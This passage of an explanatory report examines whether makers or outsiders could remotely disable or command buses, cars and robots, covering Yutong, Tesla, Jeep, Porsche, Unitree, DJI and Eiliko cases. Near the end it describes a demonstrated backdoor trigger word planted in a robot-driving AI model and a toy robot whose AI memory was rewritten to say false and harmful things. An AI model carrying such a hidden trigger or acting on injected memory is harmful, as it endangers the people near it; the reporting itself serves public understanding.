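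On 16 September 2026 Movia released an assessment by the consulting firm EY. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that the assessment gave Movia no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. For software updates, Yutong's documents matched the criteria completely. But EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. The assessment can therefore indicate whether Yutong has the right procedures on paper, but not whether a Yutong employee who ignored them could stop a bus.

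Despite the result, Movia announced that it would seek clearer contract terms on remote access, software updates and security incident reporting. Eleven days after the release, Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that many electric buses on Danish roads could be disabled over the internet and that Movia would tighten its security. This is compatible with EY's finding, because a weakness shared by buses from many countries is no reason to single out the Chinese ones.

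In August 2025, before Ruter published its results, Movia estimated that choosing European-made electric buses over Chinese ones in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year. If European buses can also receive remote updates, switching to them would change which company has remote access to the buses but would not remove that access.

### Britain moves the updates into the workshop

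The British inquiry began in November 2025, after the reports from Norway. In the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the Labour member Laurence Turner asked the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, about the buses on 12 November. She replied that her officials were working with the intelligence community and promised to keep the committee informed. Just over 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses, about 2%, were Yutongs.

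The inquiry appeared to have reached a result in early January 2026, when Chapman (2026) reported in *HUNDREDS of British buses have Chinese 'kill switch'* that officials at the transport department and the National Cyber Security Centre thought China could shut the buses down over the internet. RSIS then wrote that the inquiry had ended on 3 January and concluded that remote disabling was technically possible but that there was no evidence of such sabotage.

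The inquiry had not ended. On 8 January the transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that his department and other parts of government were "still looking at this", according to Parallel Parliament's *Buses* (2026), a record of the debate. Another minister confirmed in a written answer on 11 March, also on Parallel Parliament, that officials were still investigating. The January conclusion is best read as the view of some officials that reached the press, not a published finding. It matches Ruter's conclusion, but nothing in the reports suggests that British officials had tested a bus themselves.

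Alexander gave the government's account in a letter of 22 May 2026, which the Transport Committee published on 3 June as *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). She judged that the risk was under control. Beyond the Vote, a site that summarises parliamentary papers, quotes her as saying that the protocol for Yutong buses "requires that such updates are not undertaken remotely" and that installation takes place in a workshop or garage. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle types, had found that the protocol met the government's security expectations. Alexander also cited new UN rules on vehicle updates and advice from the operators' trade body that passengers had no cause for concern.

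Her letter does not contradict the January reports, because a bus could be technically able to accept remote updates even if staff are required to install them in a workshop. Pelican told routeone that over-the-air updates are not available on Yutongs sold in Britain, but it also described in-person installation as a procedure it had introduced earlier in 2025. In the same statement, it advised operators who disliked the over-the-air function to unplug the SIM card, which suggests that the buses have that function. The protection may therefore depend on a dealer's procedure, which the dealer could change, perhaps under pressure from Yutong.

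The procedure is a considerable obstacle while it lasts. Pelican also requires written permission from the operator before each update. Anyone at Yutong who wanted to disable 600 British buses with new software would need the dealer and the operators to approve it, and would then have to wait while mechanics installed it bus by bus. If the software did its damage immediately, the installations would stop after the first few failures. But the mechanics could unknowingly install software with a delayed fault.

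Canberra's public bus operator installs software updates itself. The minister Chris Steel, citing the local distributor, told the ACT Legislative Assembly that over-the-air updates had never been enabled on the operator's Yutong buses. Singapore's transport authority said in November 2025 that its twenty Yutong buses could not receive over-the-air updates. Two months later the acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, told parliament that authorised staff had to update the country's public buses on site, through a cable. Yutong sold more than 17,000 buses abroad in 2025, but someone who took over the company could not reach all the buses it has sold in the same way.

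Most of this relies on what makers and their dealers have said. Members of Singapore's parliament asked how the authority could independently ensure that the remote controls were off, and the Singapore Ministry of Transport has published the question with the minister's reply. The ministry said in January 2026 that independent technical assessments were under way and that manufacturers had assured it the existing electric buses could not receive remote commands.

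## Passenger cars and owners who refuse updates

Ruter could delay what Yutong sent to the buses it runs because it has staff to look after them. A private car owner usually has only the choices the maker puts on the screen. Cars are probably the largest fleet that receives over-the-air updates, with millions of vehicles from a single maker, so they provide the best evidence on whether an owner can refuse an update and how much of a fleet an update reaches.

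### Putting off an update on a Tesla

The *Software Updates* chapter of Tesla's Model S owner's manual treats downloading and installing as separate steps. The download starts automatically, usually over Wi-Fi, although Tesla also sends some updates over the mobile network when it sees a need. An owner who keeps the car off Wi-Fi will avoid most downloads, but not necessarily all.

An update normally installs only after the owner touches an icon and either starts it at once or picks a time. The owner can change that time until installation begins. The car must be in Park, and nobody can drive it during the installation, which often takes about half an hour.

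A Tesla owner can put off an update, and the manual sets no deadline. But it describes no way to refuse one permanently, and the update screen stays until the owner installs it. The warranty does not cover harm caused by failing to install an update, and some features may become inaccessible without it. An older edition of Tesla's *Software Updates* warned that the company might also be unable to diagnose and service the car. This is a mild form of withholding, since the owner keeps the old software but may lose things that came with the car. Rivian, another American maker of electric vehicles, makes declining easier. Its *R1T Owner's Guide* describes a "Not Now" button that clears the message without installing anything.

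An owner who wants to keep a car's current software has to refuse every update. Accepting one also installs the changes from those refused earlier, and the owner cannot go back to an earlier version. Even if the owner refuses every update, Tesla reserves the right to update the software during diagnosis, repair or maintenance, so the car may come back from a service with the new version.

Many of the choices also depend on a setting that the owner may have chosen years earlier. If automatic installation is on, the car installs updates at 2 a.m. when it is parked at home with more than 10% charge. The app notifies the owner when an installation is scheduled, but an owner who ignores the notification has in effect agreed. Owners can also choose to get updates early or to wait until others have installed them. Waiting means that other people test the update first, although Tesla still decides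 which cars get which release, and when.

These choices all concern installations. A maker can also alter a car's behavior by changing something on its own servers, and the owner may see no prompt. Tesla's manual does not explain what the company can change this way. Jeep's parent company reported using such a change in October 2025, after a faulty update left some of its cars without power.

### How much of the fleet an update reaches

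The best public figures come from American safety recalls. A spokesperson for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, told the news site Teslarati that a maker must start a recall for any repair that removes an unreasonable safety risk, even if the repair is only a software update. The maker then reports every quarter how many vehicles it has fixed.

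One of the largest of these recalls covered 2,031,220 Teslas because Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent the fix over the air, according to Drive Tesla's *NHTSA requests detailed data from Tesla on effectiveness of Autopilot OTA recall* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had fixed 89.7% of the cars as of its report for the first quarter of 2024, when it began notifying owners, and 98.8% by the end of 2025, which left about 24,000 cars without the fix.

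A recall of 1,849,638 Teslas, whose software could fail to detect an unlatched hood, went at least as fast. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) dates the start of owner notification to 22 September 2024, and Tesla's report for the quarter ending that month already listed 89.9% of the cars as fixed. The figure reached 97.7% a quarter later. The report does not record how Tesla delivered the fix, but owners could hardly have made 1.66 million workshop visits in that time.

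The highest figure comes from a recall of 376,241 Teslas that could lose power-steering assistance. Quartz (2026) describes the recall as another over-the-air repair. The first entry in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) is already 99.8%, but Tesla submitted it in July 2025, four months after it began notifying owners, so it may not show how many cars were repaired in the first few weeks. NHTSA's count also includes cars that turned out to need no repair, and some cars may have had the corrected software before the recall began.

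Repairs that require a visit go more slowly. Tesla recalled 3,470 cars with a badly secured seat frame and had fixed 77% of them after two and a half years, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130* (2025). A recall of 91,787 Jeep Grand Cherokee hybrids is a better comparison because that repair was also software, though dealers had to install it, according to Autosoft Today's *Loss of Drive Power*. Jeep's maker began notifying owners in October 2025, and 57% of the cars were fixed by the end of the year and 74% by the end of March, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V576* (2026). Tesla reached about 90% in less time with twenty times as many cars.

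A Tesla recall over seat-belt warnings on 125,233 cars went less well. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V376* (2026) shows only 89% fixed after more than a year and a half. It gives neither the reason for the shortfall nor the delivery method. Some of the cars may have been old or rarely online.

Other makers now use over-the-air repairs on the same scale. Ford planned to update the trailer software of about 4.38 million US vehicles between March and May 2026, according to Car Dealership Guy News' *Ford issues over-the-air software update for recall affecting 4.4M vehicles* (2026). Owners could also get the update at a dealer or have a mechanic come to them.

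Ordinary updates spread less evenly than these repairs. EV Inventory's *Latest Tesla Software Updates and Release Notes* (2026), a third-party tally, showed on 10 April 2026 that about 65% of the cars it tracked had some version of release 2026.8, and 47% had the most common single version. The fleet therefore runs several versions at once, though these figures don't measure how many owners refuse updates, because not every release is meant for every car.

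A hostile controller who sent an update today would not stop every Tesla tomorrow, because many cars would be waiting for Wi-Fi or for an owner to start the installation. The controller could get around this by sending an update whose fault appeared only months later. By then nine cars in ten might have it, if owners accepted it as readily as they accept safety repairs. Engineers and outside researchers would have some time to find the hidden fault, but most owners would have no reason to hesitate before installing the update.

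Software that reaches the cars may still not work as intended. In May 2024, when most of the recalled cars already had the Autopilot fix, NHTSA asked Tesla for data on whether it kept drivers attentive.

### The Jeeps that stopped on the road

On Friday 10 October 2025 Jeep, a brand of the carmaker Stellantis, sent out a telematics box update that made some of its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids lose power. Stellantis's American subsidiary, FCA US, explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). After the update, the telematics box and the hybrid control processor could communicate incompletely, and the processor might then reset. If that happened while the car was moving, it could lose drive power without warning. In Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* (2025), one owner describes losing power at 70 mph on an interstate,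 restarting, and losing it again about five miles later.

FCA US used its update records to identify the 24,238 cars it recalled in the United States. The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update* reports an estimated 1,707 more in Canada. Nobody has published how many of these cars stopped. By 15 October the company had 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the fault, and NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. Some owners probably appear in both counts, and others may not have complained at all. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries.

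The company cancelled the update that same evening. But a member of its support team, posting on an owners' forum as "Kori", said the company could not remove the update from cars that had already downloaded it, even if the owner had not yet seen the prompt to install it. For those cars, only the owner could still stop the installation. The Stack's *Jeep software update bricks vehicles, leaves owners stranded* reports that on Saturday the support team urged owners who saw the prompt to keep deferring. *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers* (Hurd, 2025) reports that they could defer indefinitely. Jalopnik found that Wranglers without the update appeared to keep working normally.

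The right to decline therefore protected owners, though probably few of them had distrusted the update. Most had not got round to installing it or had seen a warning in time. Stephen Gutowski, an owner who spoke to The Stack, had clicked "yes" on Friday night without really thinking about it. The next morning he read on Facebook that the update was disabling cars, so he tested his Jeep in a parking lot, where it died after about half a mile. Such warnings helped owners who had not yet installed the update only because the fault appeared within hours.

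Jeep sent a fix over the weekend, and Gutowski's car had it by Sunday morning. The car had to be switched on for at least ten minutes with good mobile reception, and Kori told owners that no pop-up would appear. Hurd reported that a second update restored the previous version of the software. FCA US described its interim remedy to NHTSA as "an update to the backend policy", which sounds more like a change on the company's servers than in the cars' software. These may be the same measure or two separate ones. Either way, Jeep seems to have changed how the cars behaved without asking their owners, a day or so after other owners had protected their cars by declining the first update. That suggests Jeep chose to show the earlier prompt, and that the cars would also accept changes without one.

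Some owners had already had their cars towed to dealers and were still without them a week later. *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) explained that rolling back the update cured the fault, but the permanent repair took longer. FCA US decided on a recall on 16 October and planned to write to owners in late November. Its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, told them that the remedy was not yet available.

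The Jeep case also bears on Yutong's assurance that its updates do not touch the systems that drive a bus. Jeep's update was only for the telematics box, but it still cut the power because the box exchanges data with the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The Autopian says this link supports features customers want, such as starting the car from an app and planning routes around the remaining electric range. Yutong may have wired its buses differently, but knowing which units an update changes is not enough to establish which functions it can stop.

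On the four grades of control, Jeep altered its cars and accidentally disabled some of them. A maker that disabled cars deliberately would not limit the damage by cancelling the update within hours, telling owners to decline it or sending a fix. It could also choose more than one model and send the update to every car at once. Accidental failures are fairly common. The Autopian reports that updates left some Rivian and Lucid cars unusable in 2023, and that an update from the radio company SiriusXM made the screens of some Audis restart repeatedly.

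### The Porsches in Russia

In late November 2025, Porsches across Russia began to shut down or fail to start. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) describes the problem as a failure of the Vehicle Tracking System, a factory-fitted alarm and tracker with a satellite link. Service requests at Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, jumped on 28 November. A Rolf representative said someone might have caused the failure deliberately, but no one has produced evidence of that.

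According to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*, Porsche said that the cars have a country-specific version of the system, for which the German parent is not responsible, and that other markets were unaffected. CarExpert's *Hacking fears as Porsches being bricked in Russia* (2025) cites a Russian report that the official importer had acknowledged the problem. Neither Porsche nor the importer gave a cause.

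An ordinary fault is a plausible cause, because Porsche's trackers had stopped engines before, outside Russia. Porsche's *Various Vehicles with 3G VTS* (2022), a bulletin for American workshops, describes cars that would not start because the tracking unit had malfunctioned. Porsche's *Engine Will Not Start* (2023), a bulletin first issued in 2020, describes tracker software that could register vibration as theft and lock the engine. In both cases the tracker blocked the engine without anyone sending a command. But faulty units usually fail one at a time, and these bulletins do not explain why hundreds of cars in Russia failed within days of each other.

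A lost connection would explain the timing better. Rolf reported that the cars had lost contact with their alarm modules, and CarExpert describes the tracker as shutting the car down when it loses its satellite signal. Russia has jammed satellite navigation in many places during the war to hinder drones, and this could have cut the signal. The end of a data service could also have cut the connection, although the cars had kept running for more than three years after Porsche suspended its Russian business in 2022. Nobody has published the tracker records that would show the cause.

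The evidence for deliberate disabling is weaker, consisting mainly of the timing, the number of cars and the political situation. Some owners got their cars going by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours or by rebooting the tracker, and some of those cars later failed again. That fits an alarm that keeps reacting to a missing signal, but it does not rule out a command, since a badly designed lock might also release when the power goes off. On present evidence, the Porsche failures show that a machine can stop working when it loses its connection, but they do not prove that a maker disabled its customers' cars.

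Even so, the case shows a limit of refusing updates, because no report suggests that the owners had installed anything before their cars failed. To protect themselves, they would have had to remove the tracker beforehand. Red Hot Cyber's *Porsche Russia Alarm Issues Spark Widespread Vehicle Immobilization* (2025) confirms that workshops could get around the block by resetting the alarm unit and taking it out. An owner cannot carry out Porsche's American procedure for this at home, because a technician must log on to Porsche's dealer network and use its diagnostic tester to make the immobiliser ignore the tracker. An owner who wants the car to run without the tracker may therefore need Porsche's help.

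### What regulators require of an update

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, sets rules for vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it. It has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. The United States does not apply it, so it did not govern the Jeep update there.

Under the regulation, a maker needs a certificate that it has a sound system for managing updates. An approval authority checks the system, and the certificate lasts three years. The maker must know which software each vehicle has, check that an update is compatible with it, and work out whether the update changes anything the authority examined when it approved the vehicle type. If so, the maker must return to the authority before releasing the update. Other updates need no separate approval.

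Before an over-the-air update, the maker must be able to tell the user its purpose, how it will change the car's functions, how long it should take and what will not work in the meantime. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded. The car must have enough power to finish the installation. If installing while driving could be unsafe, the car must prevent driving until the installation ends. If an installation fails or stops halfway, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

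The regulation thus entitles users to information but does not itself require their consent. Its rule on safe failure would also have done little for the Jeep owners, because their updates seem to have installed properly and caused trouble later. The duty to check compatibility is more relevant, because a thorough check might have caught the fault between the telematics box and the hybrid processor. Much of this depends on the maker's own assessments. An authority can withdraw the certificate of a maker that abuses its system. That threatens the maker's future approvals but does not remove an update already in the cars.

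The Chinese government has a larger role before updates are released. In February 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a joint notice on connected cars. Makers must file their over-the-air updates with the ministry, and they need permission before releasing an update that changes approved technical parameters. They must treat an update that repairs a safety defect as a recall and file it with the market regulator. They may not use updates to conceal defects. In April 2025 the ministry told carmakers to test changes to driver-assistance software properly and obtain approval before sending them to cars already sold.

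These rules make it harder for a maker to experiment on its customers, and they give officials a record of the updates it sent. A new owner of the company would have to keep filing. But the maker describes its own updates in these filings, so officials who rely on them could miss a function it didn't mention.

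## Unitree robots and DJI vacuums that outsiders could command

The Jeep update stopped cars on the road, but nobody at Jeep steered one. Steering a machine while someone else has it is the highest of the four grades of control. The best evidence for it comes from security researchers who found they could command other people's robots. Most of these robots came from two Chinese companies: Unitree, which makes four-legged and humanoid robots, and DJI, best known for drones. The research shows which channels lead into the robots and whether the maker could use them too. It cannot show what a maker would do to its customers, because the researchers were outsiders who reported the faults.

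### The tunnel in the Go1

The Go1 is a four-legged robot that Unitree launched in 2021 and has since discontinued. In March 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an analysis of its preinstalled remote-access service. The service started with the robot and opened a tunnel, a private connection that gets past an owner's firewall. AHA!'s security advisory *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) calls this an undocumented backdoor. The service gave complete remote control to "the manufacturer, and anyone in possession of the correct API key". An API key is a secret code that the service accepts as proof of permission, and Makris and Finisterre had obtained a correct one.

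Few robots were reachable when the researchers looked. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some time, but only two were still active. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who got into the service could watch an online robot's live cameras without logging in to the robot, but could take full control only if the owner had never changed the default password. Some of the robot's own programs relied on that password, as AHA! points out, so owners had a reason not to change it.

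Unitree rejected the word "backdoor". In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, it called the problem a vulnerability and said that hackers had illegally obtained the key. The company said that the service existed to let users operate their robots remotely, and that the Go1 stayed offline unless its owner connected it. The small number of active robots is consistent with the claim that the Go1 was offline by default. But an owner who fears a change of control at the company has little reason to care whether Unitree meant to hide the service, because the access was the same either way.

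Unitree also said that the cloud provider Zexi had issued and stored the key, and that Shanghai Beirui had since bought Zexi. If so, Shanghai Beirui may have acquired a way into Unitree's robots by buying a small supplier, without buying any part of Unitree.

Makris and Finisterre had told Unitree of their suspicions in December 2023, but the company acted only after they went public more than 15 months later. It then changed the key within days and shut down the whole service on 29 March 2025. AHA! still advised owners to remove the program from the robot, because the vulnerability would return if the manufacturer created another key.

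### What the G1 sends home

Unitree said that its later robots had never used this service. One of them is the G1, a humanoid with 43 joints and other movable parts. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) examined the G1 in September 2025. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. His team took its own G1 apart, copied the files from its storage, reverse-engineered the programs, and watched the network traffic while the robot ran.

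The robot contacted outside servers within five seconds of starting up. A shorter companion paper, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describes ten minutes of traffic in which the G1 sent a report every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Each report contained the battery's state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of running programs.

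Both papers also warn of covert surveillance through the robot's cameras and microphones, but the evidence for this is weaker. The companion paper says its limited inspection could not confirm that sound or pictures left the robot. But it reports a data rate of about one megabit per second on the main connection, thousands of times the rate needed to send a 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes. The extra data could be video, or the rate may have been measured during short bursts.

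Unitree says its robots work offline by default, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). It says that once a customer connects a robot, the robot may send its serial number and "health status" to servers in Singapore or in the customer's country. Battery and joint readings could count as health status, though few owners would expect that much detail.

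The G1's update service keeps its own connection open to an outside server. This connection uses a two-way messaging protocol, so the server can also send messages to the robot. The companion paper describes the connection as coordinating updates. Another connection, used for the robot's voice chat, can carry control messages. Unitree could therefore send commands to a connected G1 through these connections. It is less clear which commands the robot would carry out, because the researchers' tool recorded only what the robot sent.

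The study also found that every G1 uses the same key for the outer layer of encryption on its configuration files. The team could not fully break the second layer, which is tied to each robot's hardware. The shared key is not a signing key, and nobody can command the fleet with it, so the companion paper goes too far when it concludes that compromising one robot exposes the entire fleet. Mayoral-Vilches judged the G1's security architecture to be probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far, which raises concern about the others.

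### Getting in from nearby

A different key, shared by all the robots, caused more trouble. It protected the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect a new Unitree robot to their Wi-Fi. In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed that anyone within Bluetooth range could exploit the set-up process to take complete control of a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the affected models as the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The same flaw affected them all because they share firmware, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cyber security agency. The researchers warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby, though the demonstration they published only made a robot restart.

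They had first written to Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Some robots may not have received them. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported that Benn Jordan, a critic of the technology industry, had run commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi set-up, though that robot may just have had old software.

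Unitree has since become easier to deal with. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes reporting new flaws in the Go2 in October 2025 and getting an answer within a day. The company opened a security response centre that November and sent patches over the air in February 2026. It will probably leave one of the flaws in the education models, whose buyers need more open access to the software.

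In August 2026 Laflamme published another Bluetooth attack, on the education version of the G1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) confirms that an attacker needed to be nearby but did not need a password, and that the attack worked on firmware up to version 1.5.2. A day after publication, The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could find no confirmed fixed version for owners to install. Unitree released one on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), but Laflamme has not checked it. He believes the attack could also spread from robot to robot, and he tried this with two robots in one room.

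Robots from other makers have similar security flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes one in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use. Anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi could steer it and watch through its cameras without logging in, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, knew of no fix. The site also reports that only half of the 255 robot-specific entries in a new public database of robot weaknesses had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software.

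### Servers that did not check ownership

An attacker who goes through the maker's server doesn't need to be near the robot. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo with a game controller. The Romo is a robot vacuum that costs around $2,000. Its app includes remote control and video monitoring, as DroneDJ (2025) described at the vacuum's launch in China. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the app communicated with DJI's servers, and wrote his own app. When he connected it, nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded as if he were their owner, according to Fortune (2026).

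A server that passes commands to robots has to check that the sender is a genuine customer and that the robot belongs to that customer. DJI's server made only the first check, as DroneXL (2026) explains. Azdoufal logged in with valid credentials from his own vacuum, and the server then let him reach everyone else's vacuums.

Azdoufal could see and hear through the vacuums and obtain floor plans of the homes they cleaned. He could also drive them, which he tested with a friend, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. A post quoted in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* puts the number he could reach at more than 10,000. By either count, he could have directed a whole fleet of robots but directed very few.

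DJI fixed the main security flaw within days. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that a DJI spokesperson told The Verge the flaw was already fixed, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed the journalist thousands of robots still reporting in, including the journalist's own. DJI later acknowledged a "backend permission validation issue" and dated its two patches to 8 and 10 February. Azdoufal said other weaknesses remained, including a way around the PIN that protects the camera.

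The same fault has turned up at other makers. A researcher called tokay0 found that credentials taken from one Shark vacuum could command others in the same region of the maker's cloud, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. He tested this only on two vacuums he had bought, but in one day he counted about 674,000 that gave the kind of reply linked to the command feature. The maker, SharkNinja, fixed the fault on its servers in July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything.

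The strongest evidence that outsiders could command humanoids is *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk Qu, Xu and Xiao gave in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. They reported that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service had let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Until July 2026, the cloud service still lacked one ownership check and would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack used that gap.

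It is uncertain how many robots this put at risk. The speakers said that Unitree had sold over 50,000 G1s, according to heise's *39C3*. But Unitree (2026) says it delivered just over 5,500 humanoids in total in 2025. The company's count is probably the better guide, and only robots that were online were exposed.

In October 2026, an investigation by The Verge, summarised in TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), found that Azdoufal could also read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active Eiliko toy robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. With a reporter's permission, he also rewrote the memory of the reporter's Eiliko and changed how it answered. It then insisted that the Earth was flat and that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit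 orders. Some safeguards still worked, including a warning against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal said that an attacker could change the whole fleet at once, but he demonstrated changes on only one robot. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure.

A maker can fix a server flaw for the whole fleet in days, because there is only one system to repair. A Bluetooth flaw takes longer to fix, since every robot has to install new firmware and robots that stay offline may never get it.

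### From an outsider's access to the maker's own

TechSpot, which connects the Romo incident with American restrictions on foreign-made drones, also concluded that makers, and possibly their employees, could look into customers' homes as Azdoufal did if they had the right credentials. Whether a maker can do what an outsider has done to its robots depends on how the outsider got in.

If an outsider can command robots through the maker's server, the maker can too. Azdoufal could command the vacuums because DJI's server treated him as their owner, and DJI decides whom its server treats as an owner. A maker could prevent even itself from commanding the robots it has sold by building them to accept only commands signed on the owner's phone with a key that never leaves it. The server could then relay commands but not forge them. The Romo cannot have had this protection, because the vacuums carried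 out Azdoufal's commands although he had no such keys. DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the connections, but Azdoufal replied that encryption protects data on its way to the server, not from someone who already has access to the server.

DJI's patches stopped one customer from reaching another customer's vacuum, but the company still runs the server that passes on every command. Fixes like these protect customers from outsiders without reducing the control that a new owner of the maker would gain.

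The rule also holds when the maker and its whole fleet share a key, as with the Go1, where AHA! named the manufacturer first among those who could take control. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), outsiders could also obtain the key material that protected firmware updates for all of Unitree's current products in February 2026. A robot might therefore accept an altered update as genuine, though INCIBE knew of no public way to deliver one. Unitree has both the keys and the delivery channel, so it could send such an update without exploiting a flaw.

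The rule fails for the Bluetooth flaws because an attacker has to be within radio range of the robot. A manager in Hangzhou, where Unitree is based, couldn't use them to reach a robot in Nottingham directly. The flaws show that Unitree wrote careless software, not that it has remote control. But if the attack can spread between robots, a maker could use an online robot to reach an offline one beside it that still has the flaw. Nobody has shown this outside a test room, but it matters to an owner who keeps half a fleet offline for safety.

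Even where the rule holds, it applies to the company and not to every employee. A maker can restrict its servers to a few employees and log what they do, so a single engineer may have less access than Azdoufal found by accident. But whoever controls the company can change those restrictions.

### Seeing, moving and working

Seeing through a robot's cameras, moving it, and getting it to finish a useful task differ greatly in difficulty, but headlines about an "army" of robots treat them as one ability.

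Watching people through their robots is the easiest use of this access and works on the largest scale. The robot only has to send out what its sensors already record, and a computer can store the pictures from thousands of homes until somebody wants them. The owner may not notice, because the robot behaves normally. For someone who controls a maker of home robots, this is probably the most valuable part of the access, since a vacuum that maps every room and carries a camera is more useful for spying than for physical attacks.

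A robot's body limits what a controller could do by moving it. A Romo can roll across a floor and bump into things. Unitree lists the Go1 at 12 kg, with a load of 3 to 5 kg and a top speed of 17 km/h. It could carry a small object, but it has no arms, so it could not turn a door handle. At top speed it has about as much kinetic energy as an adult at a slow jog, so it could knock over a child or trip someone on a staircase. The older Eilik, a relative of the Eiliko, is 13 cm tall and weighs 0.23 kg, according to Robots in Life's *Eilik by Energize Lab*. It could not hurt anyone by moving.

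Even crude movements by a robot can do harm. In October 2026, police in Cologne seized a robot about 1.2 metres tall that had allegedly groped a 16-year-old girl (McKay, 2026, *German Police Investigating If Teens Were Piloting Robot That Groped 16-Year-Old Girl*). They were investigating whether two teenagers had been controlling it. Videos showed the pair walking beside the robot as it bumped into one woman and hugged others. If the teenagers were controlling it, they needed very little skill, but they were also close enough to see clearly and to pick the robot up if it fell.

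Some of a robot's limits are in its software. The speakers in the same talk on Unitree also unlocked movements that the firmware blocks on consumer models, according to the CCC, the hacker association that organises the Hamburg congress. Unitree could presumably lift those blocks with an ordinary update. The owner of a cheap G1 may therefore have a more agile robot than the brochure describes, and whoever takes control of Unitree could decide when to use that agility.

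Getting useful work out of a robot is much harder than moving it. To fetch a tool from a cupboard, a remote driver must find the cupboard, open it, recognise the tool, grip it and carry it without falling, all through the robot's cameras and with a delay on every command. None of the researchers reported doing anything like this. Mayoral-Vilches noted in 2025 that even the most successful humanoid makers had deployed only small numbers of robots in carefully controlled trials. If owners with full access and a prepared site had trouble getting work out of the robots, a stranger on the internet would not do better.

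A robot is easiest to use for the job it was built to do, which limits what a controller gains from most fleets. Someone who commanded 7,000 Romos could have them clean floors. The Eiliko is the exception because its job is to talk, which takes no strength or dexterity. When Azdoufal rewrote its answers, the toy did its full job for him, and he could have had it do so in a child's bedroom.

Getting robots to do useful work may become easier as AI models start to control their movements. Unitree has released one such model, UnifoLM-VLA-0, which *Unitree GO2 Pro Embodied AI Stack Survey* (2026) describes as an open-source vision-language-action model trained on Unitree robots. This kind of model turns camera images and instructions into movements, so a controller would need to send only the instruction and wouldn't need a skilled person for every robot. The robot would still fail at tasks the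 model had not learned.

The supplier of such a model can also hide a trigger in it. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a laboratory demonstration in which computer scientists planted a secret code word in an AI model that drives a robot, and the word set off a dangerous action. As with a delayed fault in an update, disconnecting the robot afterwards would not help, and the owner's tests would find nothing wrong until someone used the word.

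## What the buyer of iRobot acquired

On 23 January 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Shenzhen Picea Robotics became the sole owner of iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba robot vacuum. Picea gained its access to Roombas lawfully, by taking over their maker, unlike the researchers who got into DJI's vacuums. Customers still owned their Roombas, but the company those vacuums connected to now belonged to Picea.

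### From creditor to owner

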